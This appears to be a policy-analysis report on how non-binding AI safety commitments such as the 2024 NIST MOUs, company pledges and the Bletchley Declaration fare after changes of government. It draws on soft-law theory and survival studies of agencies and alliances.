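# How well non-binding AI safety commitments survive changes of government

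## What the commitments are and what it means for one to last

Non-binding AI safety commitments are written promises about how companies and governments will build, test and oversee advanced artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Most date from 2023 or later. Governments had started to worry about frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), but hardly any had laws covering them, so they asked for promises. A typical one concerns pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing a model for dangerous abilities or faults before its public release.

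Lawyers class such promises as soft law, meaning written commitments that set out how someone should behave but that no court can enforce as a treaty, statute or contract. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, gives principles, codes of conduct and declarations as the usual examples, and attributes much of their appeal to speed and cost. A multilateral treaty typically takes decades to agree, while a declaration can be ready in time for a summit. But a promise that is easy to make may also be easy to abandon, especially for a new government that never wanted it.

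The AI commitments come in three forms. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed document recording what two parties intend to do, usually without legal obligation. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a testing unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company to a government or the public, such as the safety promises seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. An intergovernmental declaration is a joint statement by states. The best-known AI example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union resolved to work together on the risks of frontier AI.

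### What makes a document non-binding

A document's title does little to settle what kind of commitment it contains. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States, sorts agreements into treaties, contracts and political commitments. A treaty is a written international agreement governed by international law. A contract is also binding, but usually under a country's national law. A political commitment rests on politics or morality alone. All three require mutual consent to some future behaviour. By that definition, a company pledge isn't an agreement, because only the company undertakes anything.

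Drafters signal whether they intend a text to be binding through their choice of words. In a treaty, "parties" "shall" do things, under "articles" that "enter into force". In a political commitment, "participants" "intend" or "seek" to do things, under "paragraphs" that "come into effect". *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024) offers diplomats a similar two-column list. These conventions are loose, though. Hollis points out that drafters can soften even "shall" by writing "shall work towards". NIST's announcement of the 2024 memoranda mostly uses the word "agreements". *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024) records that Austria has asked the UN's lawyers to reserve that word for binding texts.

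States disagree about how to establish the intent behind an agreement's wording. Some use what Hollis calls an intent test, in which they ask what the signatories meant and will look at what negotiators said at the time. Others use an objective test, judging by the subject matter, text and context, whatever the signatories say they meant. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they differ when a text reads like a treaty and one side insists that it never wanted one.

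The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that clarifies international law, is working on this question, and its drafting committee treats the participants' intent as central. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reports for the committee that a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The qualifier "normally" is there because other clauses, such as one on settling disputes, can contradict the disclaimer. One view in the committee was that the clause should create a presumption, but some members opposed this, and there was concern about giving states carte blanche. A document's label counts for less than such a clause. In a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice held that a document titled "memorandum of understanding" was a binding treaty.

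None of this applies to the agreements between agencies and AI companies, because the Commission excluded private entities from its project. Ordinary contract law determines whether those agreements are binding. In England and the United States, a promise normally becomes a contract only if each side gives something in exchange (consideration) and both intend to be bound. A pledge usually lacks consideration because the government gives nothing in return. The 2024 memoranda are less clear-cut, because the companies offer access to new models and the institute offers feedback on how to make them safer, which looks much like an exchange. An MOU of this kind falls outside contract law mainly because the parties do not intend to be bound. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* gives the usual English position that an MOU signals willingness to work together and creates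 no legal obligation unless it expressly provides for one. The university also warns its staff that the answer may differ in other jurisdictions.

Ratification, the formal act by which a state confirms that a treaty binds it, is another clue to a commitment's legal status. No state ratified the Bletchley Declaration, which suggests that it is non-binding. The lack of ratification doesn't prove this, because some treaties take effect on signature, and Hollis defines a treaty without regard to the domestic procedure behind it.

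Non-binding texts can still matter legally, as Forteau stresses at the start of the Commission's work. A court can use one to interpret a treaty, and a legislature can turn one into law. Writing a voluntary commitment into statute or regulation is called codification. Guruparan gives an example from outside AI. After the UN set out voluntary principles on business and human rights in 2011, France (in 2017) and Germany (in 2021) wrote some of the same expectations into law. Hollis observes that codification normally takes a fresh political decision. A government that wants to protect a promise from its successors therefore has to codify it before leaving office.

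### Who can end what

| Instrument | Who can end it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| MOU | Either signatory | Notice to the other side, or ceasing to cooperate |
| Company pledge | The company | An announcement, a quiet edit, or ceasing to comply |
| Declaration | Each state, for itself | A public statement, or neglect |
| Executive order | The sitting US president | A new order |
| Statute | The legislature | A repealing act |
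| Treaty | The state, usually through its government | Formal notice under the treaty's terms |

An MOU is easy to end. The *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution*, between Qatar's foreign ministry and the British government, is not about AI, but its clauses are of a familiar type. It creates no legal rights or obligations, it runs indefinitely, and either participant may terminate it at any time. Outsiders may not notice when an MOU ends. According to Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024), the UK does not publish its MOUs or register them with the UN. The Qatar MOU is evidently an exception, since it is on the government's website.

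Pledges and declarations are even easier to abandon. A company can renounce a pledge publicly, edit the web page that states it, or simply stop complying. The government that asked for the pledge cannot prevent this, and a new government can let the pledge lapse by never asking about it. One state can withdraw from a declaration while it remains in place for the others.

An executive order is a legally binding instruction from the US president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, which led to the AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. A measure can therefore be legally binding and still be short-lived. Its protection from the next government depends on how many other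 people must agree before that government can remove it.

Statutes do well by that measure, because a US president who wants one repealed needs majorities in both houses of Congress and, in practice, often sixty votes in the Senate.

Treaties are much harder to enter than to leave. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of senators to make one. UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains that the British government must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against, the government has to explain itself and a new 21-day period begins. If only the House of Lords votes against, the government can explain itself and go ahead. Lexis+'s *United Kingdom Treaty-Making and Scrutiny* gives the orthodox British view that the government needs no mandate from the legislature to make or unmake a treaty. The US Constitution has no rule on withdrawal.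 The main obstacles for a new government that wants to leave are the treaty's own terms, such as a notice period, and the reaction of the other parties.

Governments understand these differences and sometimes use two forms in one deal. Britain's hundred-year partnership with Ukraine, for example, consists of a binding treaty and a separate political agreement that holds more of the detail, according to the Welsh parliament's *International agreements* (2025).

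### Four tests of lasting

"Did the commitment survive the election?" is really four questions, and they can have different answers.

1. **Text.** Does the document still stand, or has someone withdrawn it, replaced it or let it expire?
2. **Body.** Does the office responsible for it still exist, under whatever name?
3. **Work.** Does that office still do the same work?
4. **Conduct.** Do the people who promised to behave in a certain way still behave that way?

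For the 2024 memoranda, the text is the two signed documents, the body is the institute, and the work is research into how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The conduct is the companies handing over major new models both before and after release.

Suppose a new administration keeps the documents and the office but tells the staff to examine only whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and the companies keep handing over their models. The commitment passes on text, body and conduct but fails on work, so a headline reading "AI testing deals survive" would be accurate but quite misleading. Conversely, an administration could close the office and cancel the documents while a company keeps inviting outside testers in because its customers have come to expect it.

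NIST's announcement is a small example of the gap. NIST updated the page on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's order, but the text still presents the evaluations as building on that order. Anyone who checked only the web page would not have learned that part of the evaluations' stated basis was gone.

The tests get harder to apply as one goes down the list. A public text is often easy to check. Conduct mostly takes place in private, between a company and a team of testers, and much of the evidence for it comes from what the company chooses to publish. Replacement is also hard to judge because the tests can give different results. If a new government cancels an MOU and signs another containing the same promise, the commitment has failed on text and passed on conduct. That would reassure someone who cares about the testing, but not someone who wants to know how far a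 signature can be relied on.

### Changes of government since 2023

Strictly, a change of government means that a new party or coalition takes executive office. A new leader from the same party is a weaker test, because the party that obtained the promise is still in power and would have to reject its own work to abandon it. The table lists seven handovers in five countries with national AI safety institutes.

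| Date | Country | Handover | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | UK | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) to Keir Starmer (Labour) | New party |
| 1 October 2024 | Japan | Fumio Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba (both Liberal Democratic) | New leader |
| 20 January 2025 | US | Joe Biden (Democratic) to Donald Trump (Republican) | New party |
| 14 March 2025 | Canada | Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney (both Liberal) | New leader |
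| 4 June 2025 | South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol (People Power) to Lee Jae Myung (Democratic), after acting presidents | New party |
| 21 October 2025 | Japan | Shigeru Ishiba to Sanae Takaichi (both Liberal Democratic) | New leader, new partner party |
| 20 July 2026 | UK | Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham (both Labour) | New leader |

Takaichi's arrival is a borderline case. Komeito, the Liberal Democrats' long-time coalition partner, left, and the Japan Innovation Party supported the new government from outside. That party got its first cabinet minister only in September 2026 (IANS, *Japanese PM Takaichi reshuffles cabinet, retains key ministers*, 2026). The British row for 2026 is more straightforward. Burnham is the seventh prime minister since 2016 (Lawless, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026), so a British promise that depended on one prime minister's personal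 interest would be unlikely to last long, whichever party was in power.

A change of government can only test commitments made before it. Labour's win in July 2024 tests what Britain signed at Bletchley in November 2023, but not any commitments the Labour government signed later.

### The attribution problem

The change of governing party in the United States matters most, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the US government obtained both the 2023 pledges and the 2024 memoranda. Only one such change has happened since then, so it is hard to draw conclusions.

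Trump's return to office also coincided with other events, which makes its effects hard to isolate. On the day he took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and that anyone could download. American companies now had a commercial reason to release faster and test less, whoever was president. In Britain, Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after winning the election and less than a month after Trump's inauguration. Either event could have led to the new name, or neither.

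Canada is a partly useful comparison because the Liberals held office throughout. In June 2026, Carney's government launched a national AI strategy. The announcement, Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), emphasizes adoption, opportunity and national sovereignty, and also covers trust and responsible use. A change of party can't explain that emphasis, but a change of leader might. Pressure from Washington might also explain it, in which case the American election would be an indirect cause.

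It is sometimes clear why a commitment ended. Biden's order ended because his successor revoked it. In other cases, timing can help identify the cause. If a company was already loosening a promise in early 2024, the inauguration of January 2025 did not start the process. Comparing governments can also help. If a company kept its promise to one government but dropped a similar promise to another, while facing the same competitors in both places, politics would be a better explanation than the market.

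Explaining why a commitment survived is just as hard as explaining why one failed. A memorandum still in force two years into a new presidency may be durable, or the new administration may have kept it for a purpose the old one never intended and would drop it once it stopped serving that purpose.

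## What theories of soft law predict when a government changes

Lawyers and political scientists have argued about soft law for decades, but mostly about why states that could sign a treaty choose something weaker. They rarely discuss elections. Most of their theories treat a state as a single actor, so to predict how a successor government will behave, one has to assume that it is the same state with different preferences. Theorists only occasionally do this themselves, so most of the implications for successors are inferences. They also write about agreements between states, whereas many AI commitments are between a government and a company. The reasoning about incentives still applies fairly well, though a company also has customers and investors to consider.

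### Easy to sign, easy to leave

Lipson gives the simplest account in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007). Governments choose informal agreements to avoid a visible national pledge and ratification, to move quickly and quietly, and to keep the option of changing or renouncing the deal later. Lipson compares these agreements to willows rather than oaks, because they bend when conditions change.

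The flexibility of non-binding agreements also makes them easier to abandon. Ratification is slow and public, but the debate draws in legislators, officials and private groups with a stake in the outcome. Lipson argues that these networks later sustain an agreement while governments carry it out. A government that skips ratification saves months but builds less support for the agreement.

Lipson mentions successors only in connection with secret agreements, which "poorly bind successor governments". It seems reasonable to infer that the same applies to published memoranda, since they also lack a ratification debate and the supporters it brings. Lipson also ranks promises by the level of government that makes them. On important matters, a commitment from a lower-level agency constrains a head of state less than one made by a head of state. The 2024 memoranda came from a testing unit inside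 a standards agency, so they were towards the weak end of this ranking.

A hostile successor does not always drop an informal deal at once, as SALT II shows. Jimmy Carter signed this treaty, which capped American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan campaigned against it. In March 1981, weeks after he took office, the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In May 1982 Reagan complained that it "simply legitimizes an arms race", but later that month he promised not to undercut it. As Lipson recounts in the notes, the United States exceeded the overall limits only in December 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired, by putting another bomber with cruise missiles into service.

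The unratified treaty lasted almost six years under Reagan, who came from the other party and had denounced it. Lipson's explanation is that an agreement between states enforces itself, because it lasts as long as each side thinks it gains more by keeping it than by ending it. Reagan disliked the treaty but benefited from Soviet restraint. A promise that brought the new government nothing comparable would presumably have ended sooner.

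### What binding form adds

If agreements enforce themselves, it is unclear what a treaty adds. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, approaches this question by comparing states with private firms, which usually want their contracts to be enforceable. States could make their promises more credible with treaties, monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement, but they often use none of these.

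Guzman's answer depends on a difference between breaking a contract and breaking an international agreement. A firm that breaks a contract pays the other firm damages, so the two together lose nothing. A state that breaks an agreement loses reputation, and nobody gains it. If Russia violates an arms agreement with the United States, other countries trust Russia less, but they don't trust the United States more by the same amount. States stake more reputation on a treaty than on an informal accord, so a treaty deters more violations, but each violation that still happens destroys more value.

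According to the loss avoidance theory in *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010), two governments should choose soft law when they think violation is likely whether or not the agreement is binding. A binding treaty helps only if the parties would comply with it but would violate a non-binding agreement. It makes no difference if they would comply with either, and it increases the losses from violation if they would violate either.

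Guzman and Meyer don't apply this to elections, but it extends to them easily. A hostile successor is one reason even a treaty might fail, and negotiators who expect one have a reason to keep the deal informal. If governments use soft law for the promises most likely to be broken, soft promises will fail more often than treaties even if the form itself has no effect. A simple comparison of survival rates would then exaggerate the effect of binding form.

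According to Guzman and Meyer, a party that violates an agreement faces three risks: the other side may stop complying, the other side may retaliate, and third parties may lose trust in the violator. They point out that the first threat does not deter a party whose interests have changed so that it prefers to be out of the deal. An election can suddenly change how a government sees its interests.

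A harder problem is whether a reputation for keeping promises belongs to a state or to a government. Guzman and Meyer mention this only in a footnote and leave it open. If it belongs to the state, the Trump administration inherited the Biden administration's promises, and breaking them hurts its reputation. If it belongs to the government, a new president can break a predecessor's promise with little damage to his or her own reputation, because everyone understands that somebody else made it. The answer matters a great deal for AI commitments, and it is probably somewhere in between. A foreign partner that has watched American policy swing with each election will give less weight to any promise that only one party supports.

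### Coordination, and changing the rules without leaving

Agreements that solve coordination problems hardly need enforcing, because each party wants to do what the others are doing and nobody gains by departing from the rule once they have picked it. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a non-binding agreement through which 27 countries harmonize their ship inspections. They put many memoranda between competition regulators in the same class, because these mostly arrange for agencies to share information. They expect high compliance as long as the incentives stay the same. This implies, though they do not say so, that such agreements should survive a change of government unless the new government wants something different from the relationship. A shared format for reporting AI test results would be an agreement of this kind, but a promise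 to delay a profitable release until testers have finished would not, because the company gains by breaking it.

Guzman and Meyer's other main account, the delegation theory, builds on Meyer's earlier work and treats soft law as a way to amend rules with less damage to a state's reputation. The parties in effect leave it to one influential state, or a few, to revise the rules for everybody. A government can break a rule secretly, hoping that its partners will keep complying, or openly, to change what they do. When it acts openly, it announces that the rule now requires something different, and the others decide whether to go along. If they do, the rule has changed without renegotiation, and the first mover has lost only some of its reputation. That loss is smaller under soft law than under a treaty, which makes this kind of informal amendment easier even though soft law is no easier to amend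 formally.

They expect states to use soft law in this way when the parties are unsure that today's rules will still be suitable later and doubt that they could renegotiate them, and when one state or a small group can lead the rest. Frontier AI in 2023 met these conditions fairly well. The technology was changing every few months, a global renegotiation would have been slow, and most of the leading companies were in one country.

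The American nuclear deal with India shows how a powerful state can rewrite soft law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 states, has non-binding guidelines that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal permitting that trade without first going to the group, and Congress changed American law to allow it. Other members objected, but in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade. The guidelines survived with different content. George W. Bush was president throughout, so the case supports only the claim that powerful states rewrite soft law, not any claim about changes of government. Still, it suggests that a new administration with new views, in a country others tend to follow, will redefine its commitments more often than it formally withdraws from them.

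A government can also undermine an agreement by promoting a rival one. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that states unhappy with an existing arrangement often do this, sometimes using new soft law against old soft law. They expect it mainly when powerful states disagree about who should gain and have several international forums to choose from. By this reasoning, a successor government could leave an old declaration untouched while its diplomats work on a competing one.

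### Vague terms and shallow terms

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how legally binding a text is, precision is how exactly it defines the required conduct, and delegation (a different sense from Guzman and Meyer's) is how much authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. A text can be soft on any of these. Softer agreements are easier to reach, take less sovereignty from governments and help them cope with uncertainty.

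These are reasons for choosing soft law, which is the choice Abbott and Snidal study. Precision is probably the dimension that matters most for a successor government. If a non-binding text is also vague, a new government needn't leave it. It can change what it does and say that it still complies, and if no third party has authority to interpret the text, nobody can rule otherwise. Guzman observes in *Why Isn’t There More Soft Law?* (Opinio Juris) that a vaguely worded treaty also leaves states some freedom while they still claim compliance. He suggests that states may prefer to strengthen a commitment by making it more formal rather than more exact, but admits he has no satisfying explanation for this.

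Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth (how much policy change the text demands) and from whether anyone monitors compliance. Raustiala calls binding agreements between states contracts and non-binding ones pledges, so "pledge" here does not mean a company promise. Legal form, depth and monitoring can vary independently, so a pledge may demand a lot of policy change and a contract very little.

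Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that a non-binding pledge will often change behaviour more than a binding contract would, because a government can ask for more demanding content in exchange for accepting a non-binding form. But demanding content also makes a commitment more burdensome for a successor to keep. If this trade is common, the pledges that achieve most are also the ones most at risk after an election. Monitoring offers some protection because it makes a breach visible and therefore more damaging to the government responsible. But this also gives a government that wants to withdraw quietly a reason to end the monitoring first.

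### Practice that changes what governments want

The discussion so far has assumed that a successor's preferences are fixed, so that a commitment either suits them or doesn't. Constructivists, as Shaffer and Pollack describe them, think states form their interests partly through dealing with one another. Many of them favour soft law because it lets officials meet, share information and develop a common purpose without worrying about litigation. Finnemore and Toope (2001), in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, argue that law's influence depends on its legitimacy and its fit with social practice, not only on the formal features that Abbott and Snidal emphasize.

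Non-binding pledges can also lead to binding law. Raustiala notes that pledges often contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding, and that later human rights treaties arguably build on the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

If constructivists are right, older commitments should survive a change of government better. A government that inherits twenty years of joint testing also inherits officials and companies that regard it as normal, and may regard it as normal itself. The 2024 memoranda were about five months old when Trump took office, which is hardly enough time for a norm to form. Shaffer and Pollack add that when states use soft-law forums to fight over who gains, they bargain more strategically and engage in less of the open discussion through which shared norms could develop.

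### When a successor keeps a promise: a worked illustration

Most of these accounts fit into one calculation. A successor keeps a commitment if

**its own benefit + the exit cost > the cost of compliance.**

The exit cost is what a government or company loses by dropping a commitment, in reputation, relations, money or administrative effort. Guzman, Lipson and Meyer focus mostly on this cost. Constructivists focus more on the benefit, because they think practice can change what a government values.

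These numbers are invented for illustration. Complying with the commitment is a burden of 10. The penalty for dropping it is 3 if it is non-binding and 8 if it is binding, plus another 3 in either case if it has organized supporters at home. Three possible successor governments value the promised conduct at 9, 5 and 1. Each cell adds the successor's value to the penalty, and the successor keeps the commitment if the total is above 10.

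| Successor's own benefit | Non-binding, no supporters | Binding, no supporters | Non-binding, supporters | Binding, supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen (9) | 12, keeps | 17, keeps | 15, keeps | 20, keeps |
| Lukewarm (5) | 8, drops | 13, keeps | 11, keeps | 16, keeps |
| Hostile (1) | 4, drops | 9, drops | 7, drops | 12, keeps |

The keen government keeps the commitment in every column, so binding form does not change its decision. Without organized supporters, binding form changes the decision only of a government whose benefit lies between 2 and 7. The hostile government drops the commitment either way, but loses 8 by dropping the binding version and only 3 by dropping the non-binding one. Guzman expects cautious negotiators to avoid the larger loss.

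Supporters of a non-binding commitment can keep a lukewarm government to it, as a treaty would. Binding form still matters when the successor is more hostile, because the commitment then needs both supporters and binding form to survive.

A successor can also rewrite the commitment. For the lukewarm government with a non-binding text and no organized supporters, keeping the text brings a benefit of 5 and a burden of 10, a net loss of 5, while dropping it loses 3. If a narrower version brings a benefit of 3, a burden of 4 and a reputational loss of 1, the net loss is 2, so the government rewrites. But if the original was so precise that everyone can see the change, and rewriting therefore loses 3 in reputation, the net loss is 4 and the government drops the commitment instead. Precision makes it harder for a government to weaken a commitment quietly, but sometimes makes it more likely to abandon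 the commitment openly.

Exit costs also shrink when governments face urgent pressures. Lipson points out that a reputation for reliability brings its benefits over years, so governments give it much less weight when war or economic crisis threatens. If a crisis halves the exit cost of the binding commitment from 8 to 4, the lukewarm government's total falls from 13 to 9, and the government drops a promise it would otherwise have kept. A government that believes it is losing a race to build advanced AI might reason in the same way.

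### Where exit costs come from at home

Damage to a government's reputation abroad is only one deterrent to leaving a commitment, and probably a small one for a memorandum that few foreigners have heard of. The networks that Lipson describes are a domestic deterrent. Keohane (1982), also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, suggests another. International arrangements that supply good information, partly by connecting officials in different governments, create demand for their own continuation, even after the conditions that produced them have changed. A defence ministry used to seeing test results for new AI models will not want to lose them, whoever is in office.

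Raustiala expects interest groups to push for binding agreements, partly because they think these work better and partly because a public process gives them more influence. Guzman and Meyer doubt that experienced groups would always make that choice, since a non-binding deal can sometimes get them more. Whichever form it prefers, a group that benefits from a commitment will complain when a new government drops it.

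These writers say little about what happens inside an office when a new minister arrives, so the rest is inference. Closing a unit means reassigning its staff, cancelling its contracts and answering questions from legislators, whereas leaving it alone requires no decision. Career staff know the programme and can often describe it in the new government's terms. If the legislature has committed funds for several years, a minister has to work to stop them, but if the budget needs renewing every year, the government can end the work by not renewing it. Lipson notes that agencies use informal deals partly to escape scrutiny. A low-profile deal may get through a transition unnoticed, but if somebody does notice it, few people will be ready to defend it.

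A politician who campaigned against a commitment can benefit from dropping it, at least among supporters. Trump's immediate revocation of Biden's AI order looks more like an example of this than a reluctant decision to accept political damage.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raise the main objection to reading much into compliance. They accept that states mostly comply with international agreements, but argue that states often write agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. In the illustration, these are cases where the government's own benefit already exceeds the cost, so the exit cost makes no difference. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, sees a related problem with explanations of informal cooperation that rely on states being like-minded. Like-minded states have no temptation to cheat, but they may not need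 an agreement either.

The objection applies easily to AI. A company might test its models for dangerous abilities because it fears lawsuits or wants to keep its business customers. If it also signs a pledge to test, and is still testing three years later, after an election, the pledge has survived but may have had no effect on the company's testing.

In reply, Chayes and Chayes (1993) treat both "states generally comply" and "states violate whenever it suits them" as working assumptions that no data can settle. They add that many lapses do not come from a decision to cheat. This is a reason not to read a motive into every failure, but it doesn't show that commitments themselves change what states do.

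Changes of government provide a better reply. The objection is strongest when the people who keep a promise also wrote it, because they could choose terms that suited them. A successor inherits terms that somebody else chose. Downs and colleagues themselves find that enforcement and self-interest both matter where non-compliance occurs and this kind of selection is weaker. So when a government keeps a commitment it disliked, as Reagan's did with SALT II, there is some reason to think that exit costs or inherited benefits made a difference.

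But this reply works only for governments. The 2024 elections did not replace the companies that made promises in 2023, and those companies had helped choose their own terms. The objection therefore still applies almost fully to company conduct. The best evidence against it would be a company doing something expensive because of its pledge, such as delaying a lucrative release until outside testers had finished.

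### Five predictions

The keep-or-drop calculation can explain any outcome if its inputs are estimated afterwards. A fair test has to estimate a successor's benefit from what its leaders said before they took office, and the difficulty of exit from the staff, money and monitoring in place on the day of the handover. Under that condition, the theories yield five predictions.

1. **A successor that values the content less than its predecessor did is more likely to leave, especially if the commitment is non-binding.** Lipson says that informal deals are easier to abandon, but mentions successors only for secret ones, so the general claim is an inference. It would be in trouble if openly hostile governments usually kept commitments that brought them nothing.

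2. **Successors rewrite commitments more often than they formally end them.** This is an inference from the delegation theory and from the low cost of reinterpreting a vague text. Typical signs would be a new name for the responsible body, a narrower set of tasks, or a replacement document that keeps some of the old promises.

3. **Commitments that only coordinate survive.** Guzman and Meyer expect high compliance wherever nobody gains by departing from the rule, and applying this to a new government adds only the assumption that it wants the same coordination. Technical exchanges between testing bodies should therefore outlast promises that cost a company time or money.

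4. **Commitments last longer where they have staff, monitoring and organized beneficiaries.** Lipson makes the case for supportive networks and Guzman for monitoring, while the role of career staff and budgets is an inference. The comparison has to be between commitments that the new government likes about equally, since popular programmes also tend to attract money and staff.

5. **Vague texts with little effect survive.** This follows from Downs and colleagues' objection, although they do not write about successors. A government gains almost nothing by renouncing a declaration that asks almost nothing of it. Such a text can pass the test of text for decades, whether or not anyone's work or conduct ever depended on it.

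## Statistical studies of agreements and agencies after changes of government

SALT II outlasted the election of a president who had denounced it, but one case isn't enough to establish how often that happens. Political scientists have followed hundreds of agreements and government agencies through changes of leadership and recorded which ones ended. Almost all the agreements in their samples are legally binding, so the results are better evidence about the effect of a change of government than about the effect of an agreement being non-binding.

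### How survival analysis works

Most of this research uses survival analysis, a set of methods also used in medicine to study how long patients live. The basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that an agreement or agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

A small yearly risk of closure compounds over time. If an office has a 5% chance of closing each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, its chance of lasting two presidential terms is 0.95 to the power of eight, or 66%. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, estimates that a president from the opposing party raises the yearly risk to an American agency by about 67%, which would take the office's risk from 5% to about 8.4%. The table shows how such an increase adds up.

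| First term | Second term | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly president (5% a year) | Friendly president (5%) | 66% |
| Friendly president (5%) | Hostile president (8.4%) | 57% |
| Hostile president (8.4%) | Hostile president (8.4%) | 50% |

Lewis uses a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an agency's risk of closing at any given time, without needing to know the underlying risk. The model can also use agencies still open when the data end, by counting each as having lasted at least that long.

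A sample that leaves out failures overstates survival, whatever statistical model is used. Lewis gives the example of Kaufman, who reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had closed. Kaufman's sample excluded every agency that had opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it overrepresented survivors. Judging how well AI memoranda survive by looking only at those still on government websites risks the same mistake.

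### American agencies under a hostile president

Lewis used the federal government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by 1997. That is 59%, which matches the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, but Lewis's own text says 62%.

An agency's hazard of closure was 67% higher if the White House had changed party since the agency's creation. Unified government, in which the president's party also controls Congress, roughly doubled the hazard. The hazard was highest, at more than triple, for agencies created when one party controlled both the White House and Congress and later facing the other party in control of both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

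The executive branch created the AI Safety Institute without a statute. In January 2025, control of the government passed from a Democratic president and a divided Congress to a Republican president whose party held both houses. By Lewis's estimates, that change would roughly triple an agency's yearly risk of termination. This is only a rough guide, because the data stop in 1997 and leave out offices too small to be listed in the United States Government Manual, as the institute probably would have been.

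Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to close, but neither a separate line in the federal budget nor a larger starting budget clearly reduced the risk of closure. This is mild evidence against the prediction that well-resourced commitments last longer, though a budget line is a poor measure of how many people would miss an agency's work. War raised the risk more than a hostile president alone did, but less than a complete switch of party control. The hazard of closure was about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime because presidents reorganized the government to fight. An emergency that coincides with a change of president can therefore make the new president look more destructive than he or she is.

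Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. The renaming of the US testing centre in 2025 would therefore not qualify. Even when an agency was terminated, much of its work often continued elsewhere. In the Contract with America, their platform for the 1994 elections, Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. In 1995, after winning Congress, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. They also abolished the National Biological Service, but moved most of its staff and functions to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which survived.

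### Leaders with different supporters

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. A new party does not always bring new interests into government, so they looked at whether each new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous leader. After such a change, non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but the change had no effect in democracies.

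Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Their data, described in the QoG Institute's *Change in Source of Leader Support*, cover every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were again steadier than non-democracies on votes and sanctions. On trade, however, a leader with new supporters was more likely to change policy in democracies too.

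The result for UN votes is the most relevant to soft law. Mattes (2023) explains in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that these votes are not legally binding and that the executive decides them alone. Binding agreements govern some trade, yet democracies changed their trade policy more readily than their votes. Legal form evidently does not determine which policy areas are stable. Public attention might explain the difference, since trade has obvious winners and losers and few voters follow the General Assembly. If so, commitments on AI testing were fairly safe from changes of government while testing was an obscure technical subject, and have become less safe as AI has become a major political issue.

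Mattes gives two reasons why policy in democracies stays stable when leaders change. Democratic leaders need so many supporters that one leader's coalition usually overlaps with the next one's. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow a change of policy. Trump complained constantly about NATO in his first term but never withdrew the United States, partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of it. An AI memorandum has less of this protection, because an agency can end one without asking Congress or a court. The only remaining check is officials, who can delay the change but probably can't refuse to make it.

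The overlap between coalitions may also be shrinking. Mattes worries that polarization leaves fewer voters in the middle to pull leaders towards moderate policies, and that politicians may start undoing whatever the other side did even when their own supporters gain nothing. If so, a century of data from less polarized times could make today's democracies look more dependable than they are.

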